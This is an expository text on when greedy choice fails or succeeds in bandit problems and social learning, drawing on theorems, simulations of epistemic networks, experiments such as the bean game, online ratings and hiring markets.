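smallest eigenvalue of E[X·Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀ > 0

The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a plane through the origin, and the eigenvalue condition requires that those patients still vary in every direction. With two drugs, the current estimates always divide the patients by such a plane, so each drug gets a varied group of patients however wrong the estimates are. Greedy regret then grows only logarithmically, provided few patients would do about equally well on either drug.

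This strong condition fails if any feature is the same for all patients, because one can then choose u so that no patient satisfies Xᵀu ≥ 0. Models usually include such a feature to let one drug be better than the other by a fixed amount for everyone. The condition therefore excludes the case where one drug looks worse to every patient. With more than two drugs, or without the condition, Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy choice succeeds with some positive probability.

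They also propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, for people who don't know whether the condition holds. It starts by choosing greedily and checks whether each option is still getting varied enough data. If not, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm.

Kannan and colleagues find that when each option has its own weights, greedy choice needs some initial samples of each option in addition to small noise. The required number of samples doesn't depend on T, but it grows as the noise shrinks. They construct simple problems in which greedy choice without those samples has linear regret with constant probability.

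### Private tastes

Reviews rarely record everything about the reviewer. In *Learning From Reviews*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2022) study users whose tastes are private, so later users can't see why someone chose an option. According to Raghavan and colleagues, Acemoglu and his coauthors prove that greedy choice works well in this setting if tastes vary enough that each arriving user has at least some fixed probability of inherently preferring each option.

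In the restaurant town, one visitor in twenty might love the better restaurant's fish soup enough to go there whatever the reviews say. These visitors provide new reviews, as the random choices discussed earlier do, but without the lasting loss, because they are eating where they want to eat. Later readers have to allow for the fact that these reviewers especially like the place. If everyone has much the same taste, or the soup lovers are very rare, the better restaurant gets too few new reviews, and visitors can again settle on the worse one.

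The results for visible contexts have a similar limit. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys are common again if rewards only have to be similar for similar users and options, because young users' reactions may then be of little help in predicting those of old users. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) notes that the existing guarantees for greedy choice with contexts cover only linear rewards, highly varied contexts and environments that don't change over time. If an option improves after people stop choosing it, past variation in contexts does little to reveal the improvement.

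### Very many good options

Greedy choice can also do well with unrelated options if many of them are nearly best. It may still miss the best one, but it will probably settle on something almost as good.

A restaurant that pleases nine diners in ten has a 5/9 chance of its running average never falling below 0.8, and so a 44% chance of it falling below 0.8 at some point. With ten such restaurants, the chance that this happens to all of them is about 0.0003. If even one stays at or above 0.8, greedy visitors can't settle permanently on a restaurant that pleases fewer than eight in ten, because the worse restaurant's average would eventually fall below the good one's.

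*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) analyses this effect for T choices among k options whose means come from a common prior, such as a uniform one between 0 and 1. Every algorithm has average regret at least on the order of the smaller of k and √T. For 0-or-1 outcomes, greedy regret is at most on the order of the larger of k and T/k, up to logarithmic factors. The k term comes from trying every option once, and the T/k term from the chance of missing the very best ones. When k = √T, both terms equal √T, which matches the lower bound, so greedy choice does about as well as any algorithm can.

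With more options than that, it is better to pick about √T of them at random and ignore the rest. For T = 10,000 choices, this means 100 options. Trying thousands of restaurants once each would use up much of the time, and the best of 100 is already close to perfect under a uniform prior.

For more general outcomes, including normally distributed ones, the proven bound is weaker. Regret is at most of order T^(2/3) if one starts with about T^(2/3) randomly chosen options. The constants are also large, so with a uniform prior, 0-or-1 outcomes and T = 10,000, the theorem applies only when there are at least about 280 options.

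The practical case therefore depends more on simulations. Bayati and colleagues ran 400 simulations at each of two settings with many options. Greedy choice on a random subset of the options had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and versions of both that also used a subset. The exploring algorithms spent too long on mediocre options. Another experiment used contexts from a letter-recognition data set with synthetic rewards. Greedy choice did well with 300 options but much worse with eight, particularly when the contexts had only two dimensions.

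Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, drop the prior and give a bound for any set of K options. If N(ε) options are within ε of the best, greedy regret is at most

T · exp(−N(ε) · ε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + (the sum of all gaps)

for every positive ε. The first term covers the case where all the nearly best options start badly, and the second covers settling on one that is slightly worse than the best. The bound is cautious. With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it takes about 1,840 nearly best options to bring the first term down to 1.

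They apply this bound to options on a continuous scale, such as prices, where a smooth reward function guarantees many good options near the best one. Greedy choice on a grid then has sublinear regret if the grid gets finer as T grows. For one kind of smooth function, greedy choice has a smaller upper bound on regret than MOSS, an exploring algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate, up to about T = 12,000. If the function's smoothness is unknown, the greedy bound is smaller than the bound for another algorithm, MeDZO, up to about T = 1.9 × 10⁴⁶. These upper bounds may be loose by different amounts, so comparing them doesn't show which algorithm has less regret at a given T.

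These results are consistent with the theorem about decoys. If the number of unrelated options is fixed while T grows, greedy choice's regret still grows linearly. But the loss per choice is small, and an exploring algorithm may take a very long time to catch up.

### Short horizons

Few real decisions go on forever. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, argue that over a fixed number of choices it can be better to accept a small risk of permanent failure than to pay for continued exploration. They change the greedy score of an option to

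(number of successes + α) / (number of trials + β)

With α = β = 3, every restaurant starts with three imaginary good reviews. One bad review then lowers its score to 3/4 instead of 0, and the score drops below that of a rival that stays at 0.5 only after four bad reviews in a row. This is a form of optimism, but the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/n as real reviews accumulate, faster than the 1/√n of the optimists described earlier.

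Zhou and colleagues split regret into the expected loss from settling on a wrong option, which grows with the horizon T, and the loss from taking longer to abandon bad options, which doesn't. Stronger regularisation (larger α and β) makes the first loss fall exponentially but the second rise, so one can tune α and β to the horizon. In their simulations, the tuned rule matched or beat Thompson sampling and an approximate Gittins index over a wide range of problems. For any fixed α and β, some chance of settling on a wrong option remains, so the advantage would disappear over a long enough horizon.

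### A comparison on more than 500 data sets

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested greedy choice with contexts against exploring algorithms on real data. They used 525 data sets in which each case belongs to one of several classes, five in which a case can have several labels, and three with graded costs. An algorithm received the features of a case, chose a label and got feedback only on that label, either whether it was right or what it cost. All the algorithms used linear models and updated them after each case.

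The table shows the number of data sets on which the greedy algorithm did significantly better than another algorithm, minus the number on which it did significantly worse, so positive numbers favour the greedy algorithm. RegCB is an optimistic algorithm similar to UCB, Cover-NU chooses among a varied set of policies, and greedy bagging approximates Thompson sampling.

| Greedy compared with | 330 data sets, fixed settings, costs coded −1/0 | 330 data sets, fixed settings, costs coded 0/1 | 530 data sets, tuned settings, costs coded −1/0 | 530 data sets, tuned settings, costs coded 0/1 |
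|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| Greedy bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| ε-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

Greedy choice is a close second to RegCB in the first column. It also beats ε-greedy in every column, which suggests that exploring uniformly at random often wasted choices on these data.

The greedy algorithm does worse in the table's other columns. Just coding a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1, instead of −1 and 0, puts it well behind RegCB. It falls further behind when the researchers pick the best settings for each data set afterwards. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the greedy algorithm has fewer settings to adjust and nobody can tune with hindsight in real use. Bastani and colleagues cite an early version of the study as showing that greedy choice outperformed a wide range of algorithms on more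 than 400 data sets, a stronger claim than this table supports.

Greedy choice did best on data sets where ordinary supervised learning, which sees all the right answers, makes few errors. On some others it explored too little, and Cover-NU did much better. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the greedy algorithm may succeed because contexts vary, and because random tie-breaking and the way the models update add accidental variation.

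The test's design probably helped too. In a classification data set, each label is the right answer for some cases, so no option is best for all of them. This resembles a news site with varied readers more than a town where nearly everyone would prefer the same restaurant. The researchers also shuffled the cases to keep conditions the same throughout.

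## Does sharing more information help a group or hurt it?

Sharing more information usually helps a group, but it can hurt greedy people who have trouble telling which of two options is better. When everyone sees the same results, a run of bad luck may make them all give up on the better option at once. If people hear from only a few others, some of them miss the unlucky results and keep trying the better option.

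The agents in earlier examples could nearly always see the complete record of outcomes. This roughly describes a review site, but doctors, farmers and scientists learn much of what they know from particular colleagues and neighbours.

### Herding is a different problem

In herding, people see what others chose but not the private information behind the choice. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. The following example is a simplified version of one that Zollman gives using marbles in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025).

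A bag contains either two-thirds red marbles or two-thirds blue ones, with equal probability. People take turns to draw one marble in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. Each gets a prize for being right. Suppose the bag is mostly blue, but the first two people happen to draw red and both announce red. The third person draws blue. That makes two red marbles against one blue, so the third person also announces red. The fourth person learns nothing from this, because the third would have said red with either marble. The fourth person and everyone after therefore also announce red, whatever they draw. Economists call this an informational cascade.

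If the second person trusts their own marble whenever it differs from the first person's, a long line of people ends up in a cascade on the wrong colour with probability 1/5. If 100 people instead showed each other their marbles and went with the majority, they would be wrong with a probability of only about 0.0003, because the group as a whole already has the information it needs.

Sharing reviews doesn't help greedy diners who are stuck at the worse restaurant. They can already see every review, and nobody is eating at the better restaurant to write the ones that would correct their mistake.

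A cascade can also end if someone has private evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd's choices. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2011) proves that large groups learn the truth in almost all reasonable networks if there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be, as long as people observe someone who chose recently. Groups in most networks don't learn the truth if the strength of private evidence is limited.

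According to Zollman's survey, groups in laboratory versions of the marble game mostly fail in the predicted way. Some participants, however, trust their own marble when they should follow the crowd. This gives later participants new information, so these participants are in effect exploring, whether or not they mean to.

### Learning from neighbours

In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) studied people in a network who see only their neighbours' choices and results. Each person updates their beliefs from these results and then greedily picks the option with the highest expected payoff. They don't consider what a neighbour's choice might reveal about results further away.

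Bala and Goyal prove that everyone in a connected network gets the same payoff in the long run. To see why, suppose two neighbours used different options forever, one with an average payoff of 0.6 and the other 0.5. The person getting 0.5 would keep seeing the neighbour's results, learn that the neighbour's option is better, and switch. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbours, so if the options have different payoffs, everyone ends up choosing the same one.

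Everyone in a group may agree on the worse option. Bala and Goyal find that whether a group chooses the better one depends on people's initial beliefs, on who observes whom, and on how much each choice reveals. For example, if everyone starts by thinking that a new option is probably worse than a familiar one, nobody tries it, no matter who observes whom.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes two of Bala and Goyal's cases. In the first, infinitely many people stand in a line, and each sees only the person on either side. If initial beliefs vary enough, optimists all along the line try the new option. Optimists who are far apart share no neighbours, so bad luck for one doesn't affect the other. Bala and Goyal call this local independence. With infinitely many separate chances, some optimist is certain to get results good enough to keep using the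 new option forever, and by the agreement result everyone else eventually follows.

In the second case, Bala and Goyal add a "royal family", a small group that everyone can see. Everyone now has more information than before, yet success is no longer certain, because a run of bad results in the royal family can put the whole line off the new option at once. (This assumes a limit on how confident people are at the start, since otherwise a few would ignore any amount of bad news.)

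### Four researchers and a new treatment

Zollman asked whether this also happens in small groups. He begins with four medical researchers, A to D, who hold different beliefs about whether a new treatment is better than the old one. C and D think it probably is, so they test it, while A and B keep using the old treatment. The new treatment is in fact better, but each test has a 0.4 probability of a discouraging result, compared with 0.6 if the treatment were worse. The table shows how strongly each researcher believes the new treatment is better, in the case where both results are discouraging.

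| Researcher | Starting belief | Belief after seeing both results | Belief after seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four beliefs are below one half, and nobody tests the new treatment again. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they don't share, D stays optimistic and runs another test.

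D might still give up later, so the first round alone doesn't prove that sharing is harmful. But suppose each later test is discouraging with probability 0.4 and encouraging by the same amount with probability 0.6. If the four share everything, they eventually abandon the better treatment with probability 4/9, or 0.44. If C and D never share results with each other, C gives up with probability 2/3 and D with probability 4/9. Their results are independent, so the probability that both give up is only 0.30. However, A and B then never hear about the new treatment's successes. A group therefore needs enough links for good news to spread eventually, but not so many that bad news reaches everyone first.

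### Zollman's simulations

In the simulations, the old treatment works with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.501. The researchers know the first figure, but think the second could be either 0.501 or 0.499. Each run proceeds as follows:

1. Each researcher starts with a random belief between 0 and 1 that the new treatment is better.
2. Each gives 1,000 patients the treatment that they currently think is better.
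3. Each uses Bayes' rule to update their belief from their own results and those of their neighbours.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until either nobody uses the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Zollman compared three networks, with 10,000 runs for each group size. In the cycle, researchers form a ring and see only the results of the two people next to them. The wheel is a cycle in which one person is also linked to everyone else. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, but the cycle was also the slowest and the complete network the fastest.

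He then tried every possible network of up to six researchers. The six-person networks succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of runs, and those with fewer links tended to do better. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two. The most reliable networks were also much slower, and a small gain in reliability sometimes took a lot of extra time. Whether some members had more links than others made no difference to success, so the wheel seems to do worse than the cycle because its members share more, not because one of them is at the centre.

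One can work out how often the complete network should fail. Everyone there sees the same data, so the researcher who starts out most optimistic is always the last to give up. If her initial belief is M, which is above one half, the group abandons the better treatment with probability at most

(1 − M)/M

This follows from Ville's inequality, like the earlier result about a gambler in a fair game. If N researchers start with random beliefs, this limit averages about 1/(N − 1). The average is 0.19 for six researchers, 0.11 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. Larger groups do better because they are more likely to include someone very hard to discourage.

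Limiting communication also helps because, in a sparse network, even moderately optimistic researchers can keep using the new treatment if the results near them are good. Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one over 100 runs each. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no users left a round later.

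### The history of ulcers

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. Scientists suggested as early as 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and both this theory and the rival stomach acid theory had supporters for decades. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach in 1979. He and Barry Marshall later showed that these bacteria are the main cause of ulcers, and the two won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. Zollman suggests that things might have gone better if Palmer's study had convinced fewer people.

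This looks a lot like a learning failure, since researchers stopped collecting the data that would have shown their mistake. But Palmer missed the bacteria at least partly because he used a stain that doesn't show them well, and another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have given the same answer. It's also unclear whether less communication would have helped. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but couldn't get his results published. Sharing them more widely might have corrected the mistake sooner.

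### How narrow is the effect?

Zollman chose a very hard problem. With 1,000 patients, the typical error in a success rate is about 0.016, sixteen times the difference between the two treatments. One researcher's results would typically move a belief of 0.50 only to about 0.53 or 0.47.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with easier problems. When the new treatment's success rate was raised to 0.51, the cycle's advantage over the complete network in a group of ten fell below two percentage points. At 0.525 and above, it disappeared. At 0.525, one researcher's 1,000 patients are usually enough to show whether the true rate is 0.525 or 0.475, so the group is very unlikely to be misled. Zollman had written that his ranking of the networks held for any settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse,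 but they found no detectable difference between the networks over most of the range they tested.

They also found that the advantage shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. The complete network's failure rate of 0.88% is close to the limit of about 1% derived above. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

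That is a long wait for a gain of less than one percentage point. If a tenth of the cycle's patients received the worse treatment during those 1,977 rounds, the complete network's rare failures would take about 22,000 rounds to do as much harm. By then, the researchers would have treated more than two billion patients.

However, the range of success rates looks narrow partly because each researcher treats 1,000 patients between updates. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle's advantage grows when this number falls. The information in one round is roughly proportional to the number of patients times the square of the difference in success rates, so a difference of 0.1 with ten patients per round is about as hard to detect as a difference of 0.01 with 1,000. People who update after every few outcomes, as diners do, could therefore have the same problem even when their options differ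 much more.

Rosenstock and colleagues also re-examined a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight agents follow the ε-greedy rule. When agents rarely explored at random (ε = 0.05), those in a cycle earned more than those in a complete network. When they explored often (ε = 0.35), the complete network did better. Agents who explore often don't need a sparser network to keep them from agreeing too early, and they make better use of the extra data. Both differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

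In his 2025 survey, Zollman accepts that diversity of opinion matters little on easy problems but maintains that it helps on hard ones. He also says that many ways of preserving it have serious drawbacks, including slower agreement.

### Searching for better solutions

Researchers have found a similar disagreement about groups that search a very large number of possible solutions. Imagine cooks who improve a recipe by changing one ingredient at a time. Each recipe has a fixed quality that one tasting reveals, so a cook can't misjudge it through bad luck. But a cook may reach a recipe that no single change improves, even though a very different recipe would be much better. Researchers describe this as a landscape with many peaks, where someone who only walks uphill can get stuck on a low one.

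In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of agents who searched such a landscape and copied more successful neighbours. In the long run, groups whose agents saw only a few others nearby found better solutions than groups whose agents all saw one another. When one agent in a fully connected group finds a decent peak, the others all move there and stop searching elsewhere.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in 2012 from an experiment with people. They compared eight networks and concluded that the ones that spread information faster did "unambiguously better". (Zollman's survey lists this experiment among those in which limiting information helped, which is the wrong way round.)

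The two studies differ in several ways. Lazer and Friedman's solutions consisted of many features whose effects depended on each other, while Mason and Watts's participants searched a two-dimensional landscape. Lazer and Friedman's finding is about the long run, and an experiment with people can't last nearly as long as a simulation. The simulated agents also copy the best solution they see, which people don't necessarily do.

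Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, show that this last difference could be enough. They simulated ten networks and could produce either result by changing how agents learn from each other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, sparse networks are better when people copy the most successful person they can see, and dense ones are better when people adopt the most common solution. A likely reason is that early in the search hardly any two people have the same solution, so there is no majority to follow and they keep looking.

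*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers another explanation. Each of its 16 simulated agents has a skill that lets it see some solutions others would miss. An agent can copy its best neighbour, or it can collaborate by asking what its neighbours would try in its place. Agents connected in a line did better than agents in a complete network when they only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. Compared with working alone, copying raised the average quality of the group's solutions but lowered the quality of the best one. Agents did well on both measures if they collaborated first and copied later.

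Akçakır and colleagues say that this resolves the conflict between the earlier studies. A single model can produce both results, but that isn't evidence that Mason and Watts's participants were collaborating in this sense.

Other experiments with people fit the idea that dense networks are risky because people copy the best solution they see. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 data science competitions in which participants searched greedily and adopted only better solutions. Groups consistently found better solutions when their networks spread information slowly. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Group members tended to converge on similar answers even when a different answer was equally good.

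What people share may also matter. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a complex problem and varied how tightly their networks clustered. People in tight clusters gathered more varied facts but came up with less varied theories. For a group that shares everything, the danger seems to come more from adopting the same answer than from having the same facts.

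### When disagreement does the work of exploration

People who disagree choose different options, and so produce data on all of them. Nobody has to choose an option they think is worse, because a researcher who tests an unpopular treatment believes it is the better one. Disagreement therefore helps only if someone favours the neglected option. The earlier visitors all preferred the old restaurant to the new one, so hiding reviews from them would not get anyone to try the new one.

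In a complete network, everyone sees the same data, so people disagree only if they started with different beliefs. Suppose ten researchers in such a network all start with a belief of 0.51 in the treatment that is actually better. If results arrive in small enough batches, they abandon it with probability close to 0.49/0.51, or 0.96, and adding more researchers with the same belief wouldn't help. If their starting beliefs are random, the probability is at most 0.11. In a sparse network, even people who start with identical beliefs soon disagree because they see different results.

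The disagreement also has to end if the group is to settle on a treatment. In 2010 Zollman simulated researchers who were uncertain about both treatments and gave some groups very strong initial beliefs. In those groups the complete network was the most reliable, because stubborn researchers need a lot of data to change their minds. But when stubborn researchers also had few links, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* raises the same concern about other ways of keeping a scientific community diverse.

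Group members can preserve disagreement without cutting communication links if they copy each other less eagerly. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, agents who moved to a randomly chosen better solution could outperform agents who always moved to the best one. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that scientists could keep testing a theory that looks less promising, or require more data before dropping it. Both methods let everyone use all the evidence, so they are more attractive than giving scientists less information, especially when good data is scarce.

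Simulations in *The Mix Matters* also suggest that greedy choice is the underlying problem. When scientists in a model like Zollman's moved their beliefs towards those of colleagues who disagreed with them, this harmed the group's inquiry if they mainly pursued the hypothesis that looked best, but not if they explored more. So a group that can get its members to explore has little reason to restrict what they hear. If it can't, restricting some of that information may be the next best option, and a platform that controls what its users see could do this deliberately.

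## Has the failure been observed in people and markets?

The failure has been observed in laboratory experiments, where people who learn only from the options they try keep avoiding some good ones. The evidence from markets is less direct, because researchers rarely know which restaurant or job applicant was the best. People also copy each other, dislike risk and hold prejudices, and any of these can lead them to pass over a good option.

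### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will tend to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even without disliking risk or change. They named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. The effect offers another explanation for why people and organisations often seem to avoid risk and resist change, which observers usually put down to character or culture.

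Suppose one restaurant always serves an average dinner, while another is equally likely to serve a better one or one that is worse by the same amount. A diner who doesn't mind risk keeps going to the second restaurant until bad dinners there outnumber good ones, then switches permanently to the first. About 75% of such diners switch within ten evenings and 92% within a hundred. Someone watching them would probably conclude that people dislike risk.

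It is hard to tell the hot stove effect from risk aversion just by watching what people choose. An experimenter can also show people what they would have got from the option they refused. If they avoided it only because of early bad luck, this should correct their opinion of it.

### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), ran such an experiment with a computer game about beans. The beans differed in shape, from round to oblong, and in their number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy and eating a bad one took away 10. Players also lost one unit per turn and "died" if their energy reached zero. They saw 36 different beans three times each, and learned whether a bean was good or bad only by eating it. Similar beans tended to have the same value, but no simple rule such as "round beans are good" worked.

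The first experiment had 88 students, who earned five cents for each unit of energy they had left at the end of the game. When they later judged beans as good or bad without feedback, they were right about 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. The researchers had swapped the good and bad beans for half the students, so the beans' appearance didn't explain the difference. During the game, students got better at refusing bad beans, but they ate good ones no more often at the end than at the start.

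An alternative explanation is that people pay more attention to losses than to gains. To test it, Fazio and colleagues had 208 students play a version for points, and told half of them how each bean they refused would have changed their score. In this group, players no longer learned bad beans and good beans unequally well. The difference remained large among players who saw results only for the beans they accepted. If players had remembered losses better, the difference should have appeared in both groups. The results were also the same whether players were instructed to win points or to avoid losses.

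This is the clearest evidence that missing information causes the error. Seeing every result changed which beans players got wrong, but it apparently did not make them more accurate overall, which is puzzling.

Two further experiments changed how willing people were to try a bean. In one, some of the 130 students guided a cartoon mouse through a maze to cheese between rounds, while others helped it escape from a hawk. The cheese group accepted 69% of beans and the hawk group 56%. In the other, good beans earned 10 points and bad ones lost 2 for some of the 137 students, and the amounts were swapped for the others. Students accepted 73% of beans when the gains were large and 63% when the losses were large. In both experiments, the group that tried more beans had a smaller gap between its accuracy on bad beans and on good ones, but the gap remained. Caution therefore contributes to the error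 by reducing how much people try.

People were also biased against unfamiliar beans. When a new bean was equally similar to known good and known bad ones, players tended to call it bad, even if they had seen every result during the game. Fazio and colleagues compared the players with a simulated neural network that had no built-in bias of this kind. When the network learned only from beans it "ate", it classified nearly all the bad beans correctly but only 70% of the good ones. It made no errors when it learned from every bean. The network did not show the players' added bias against new beans, which suggests that this bias came from something other than missing information.

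The bean game differs from the restaurant town in two ways. A bean always has the same effect, so the errors came from confusing similar beans and not from an unlucky first result. Players also kept the benefit of what they learned. If a player has no idea whether a bean is good, trying it in the points version gains nothing on average the first time, but learning whether it is good is worth an average of 10 points over the next two meetings. Even so, the students who did the maze puzzles refused a quarter of the good beans in the first round. People can evidently explore too little even when they themselves would benefit from exploring more.

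### Advice from earlier players

In a fifth experiment, Fazio and colleagues gave 75 students a handwritten report, supposedly from a successful earlier player, advising them either to eat or to avoid round beans with few speckles. A second report, supposedly from someone who had followed the advice, said it had helped. Some students received correct advice and others received incorrect advice.

Students who heard that bad beans were good tried them, lost energy and changed their minds. By their fourth encounter with such a bean, they avoided it as often as students who had received a correct warning. But students who heard that good beans were bad tried them less often from the start, and this hardly changed over 15 encounters. In the final test, they did much worse on these beans than any other group.

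This is close to a bandit experiment with successive players, but the researchers wrote the reports themselves. A real player who had avoided the beans throughout could honestly pass on the same warning, because nothing in the game had contradicted it. The experiment doesn't show how often such warnings would arise or how long they would last.

Imitation also played some part. Even among students who had tried the good beans equally often, those given the false warning were more likely to call them bad at the end. The warning had to be convincing, since an earlier experiment with milder advice and no second report found no overall effect. The same pattern did appear there among the roughly half of participants who followed the advice at first.

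### Online ratings

In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2018), Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with high averages attract more new ratings than items with low ones. They call this endogenous crowd formation because an item's current average influences who tries and rates it next. In their simulations, this makes average ratings too low, especially for items with few ratings.

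Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the hot stove effect to people who try a poorly rated option less often without giving it up. Suppose a restaurant pleases six diners in ten, and every diner leaves a review. If the first review is good, nine more people come, but if it is bad, only one does. The expected share of good reviews is then 0.64 after a good first review and 0.30 after a bad one. Since the first review is good with probability 0.6, the overall expected share is about 0.50 instead of 0.60. A bad first review lowers the average so much because there is only one other review to balance it.

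The error fades if customers keep coming and leaving reviews. After a hundred more reviews, a bad first review lowers the expected average rating by less than 0.01. Biased ratings are therefore weaker evidence than an observed learning failure would be, because customers may still find the better restaurant later.

The pattern in the 80 million ratings also has more than one possible cause. A good restaurant would attract more customers than a bad one even if nobody read reviews, and this alone wouldn't bias its average rating. The bias arises only if customers respond to early ratings that are high or low by chance. Le Mens and colleagues also support their explanation with an experiment, which helps because an experimenter can know the true quality of each item.

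Ratings are not always independent, either. The American Marketing Association's *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (2019) describes research on how other people's opinions sway reviewers. If diners rate a restaurant lower because earlier ratings were low, its rating can stay low even when it is full every night. *Beyond the Stars* (2025) lists other problems with field data: researchers can't see every aspect of quality, sellers may change their prices in response to ratings, and the people who buy and rate a product aren't a random sample. It therefore uses an artificial market in which the products are quizzes and the ratings have real financial consequences.

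Popularity can mislead people too. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. Seeing these counts made the popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. The same song could do well in one group and poorly in another.

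This resembles a town that settles on the wrong restaurant, but imitation can leave items overrated as well as underrated. A download count never falls, so a mediocre song with a lucky start keeps its advantage even if many listeners are disappointed. An average rating would fall, so a lack of exploration should leave mostly underrated items. The downward bias that Le Mens and colleagues describe fits a lack of exploration better than imitation, although both probably operate on most sites.

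### Inexperienced workers

Employers often prefer workers with a track record, but a worker can get one only if somebody hires them first. Suppose an experienced worker is worth $60 per job to any employer, while a novice is worth $100 with probability 0.3 and $20 otherwise, or $44 on average. If both ask for the same pay, hiring the novice for one job loses $16 on average compared with hiring the experienced worker. But a good novice produces $40 more than the experienced worker on each later job. With a 0.3 chance that the novice is good, the expected gain is $12 per later job, so two later jobs are enough to make the trial worthwhile.

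However, the first employer may get none of this gain. If the novice's good review is public, other employers compete to hire the novice, whose pay rises. The first employer has lost $16, and the benefit goes mainly to the worker, whereas in the restaurant town the benefit of a trial goes to later diners. An employer who could keep the review secret would have more reason to take the risk.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this argument in an online job market. She hired 952 randomly selected workers and gave each a detailed or brief public evaluation. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and detailed evaluations helped more than brief ones. Under assumptions she considers plausible, the experiment's benefits to the market as a whole exceeded its cost.

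Random selection rules out that the workers she hired were simply better than the rest. A first job could still have helped by giving people practice or confidence. But a longer review doesn't give anyone more practice, so the advantage of detailed evaluations suggests that employers were responding to the information. This supports the claim that employers had learned too little about novices, but it doesn't explain why they had avoided them. An employer who dislikes risk would avoid novices even if no rival could benefit from the trial.

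The argument also assumes that novices can't make up for the first employer's expected loss. In the example, a novice could do so by offering to work for $16 less. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, report that few novices on a global freelancing platform lower their wages in this way. Their survey suggests that this is because workers fear employers will take a low wage as a sign of low quality, and because they are unsure how good they are. To study how employers react, Ahmed and colleagues randomly varied the wages that novices asked for in applications to 703 jobs.

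### Groups that employers rarely hire

Employers can also know too little about a whole group. In statistical discrimination, employers judge a person by what they believe about the person's group rather than acting on dislike. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), Junpei Komiyama and Shunya Noda model this as a bandit problem. One firm at a time greedily hires one of several candidates. Firms see the candidates' characteristics and learn from earlier hires how these relate to skill, but the relationship may differ between groups.

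If firms start by underestimating workers from a minority group, they rarely hire them and so rarely get the data that would correct the mistake. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that the result can be inefficient as well as unfair, because firms pass over better workers. It also describes a model by Che, Kim and Zhong in which ratings and recommendations create a similar "learning trap", where the market learns little about people from a disfavoured group.

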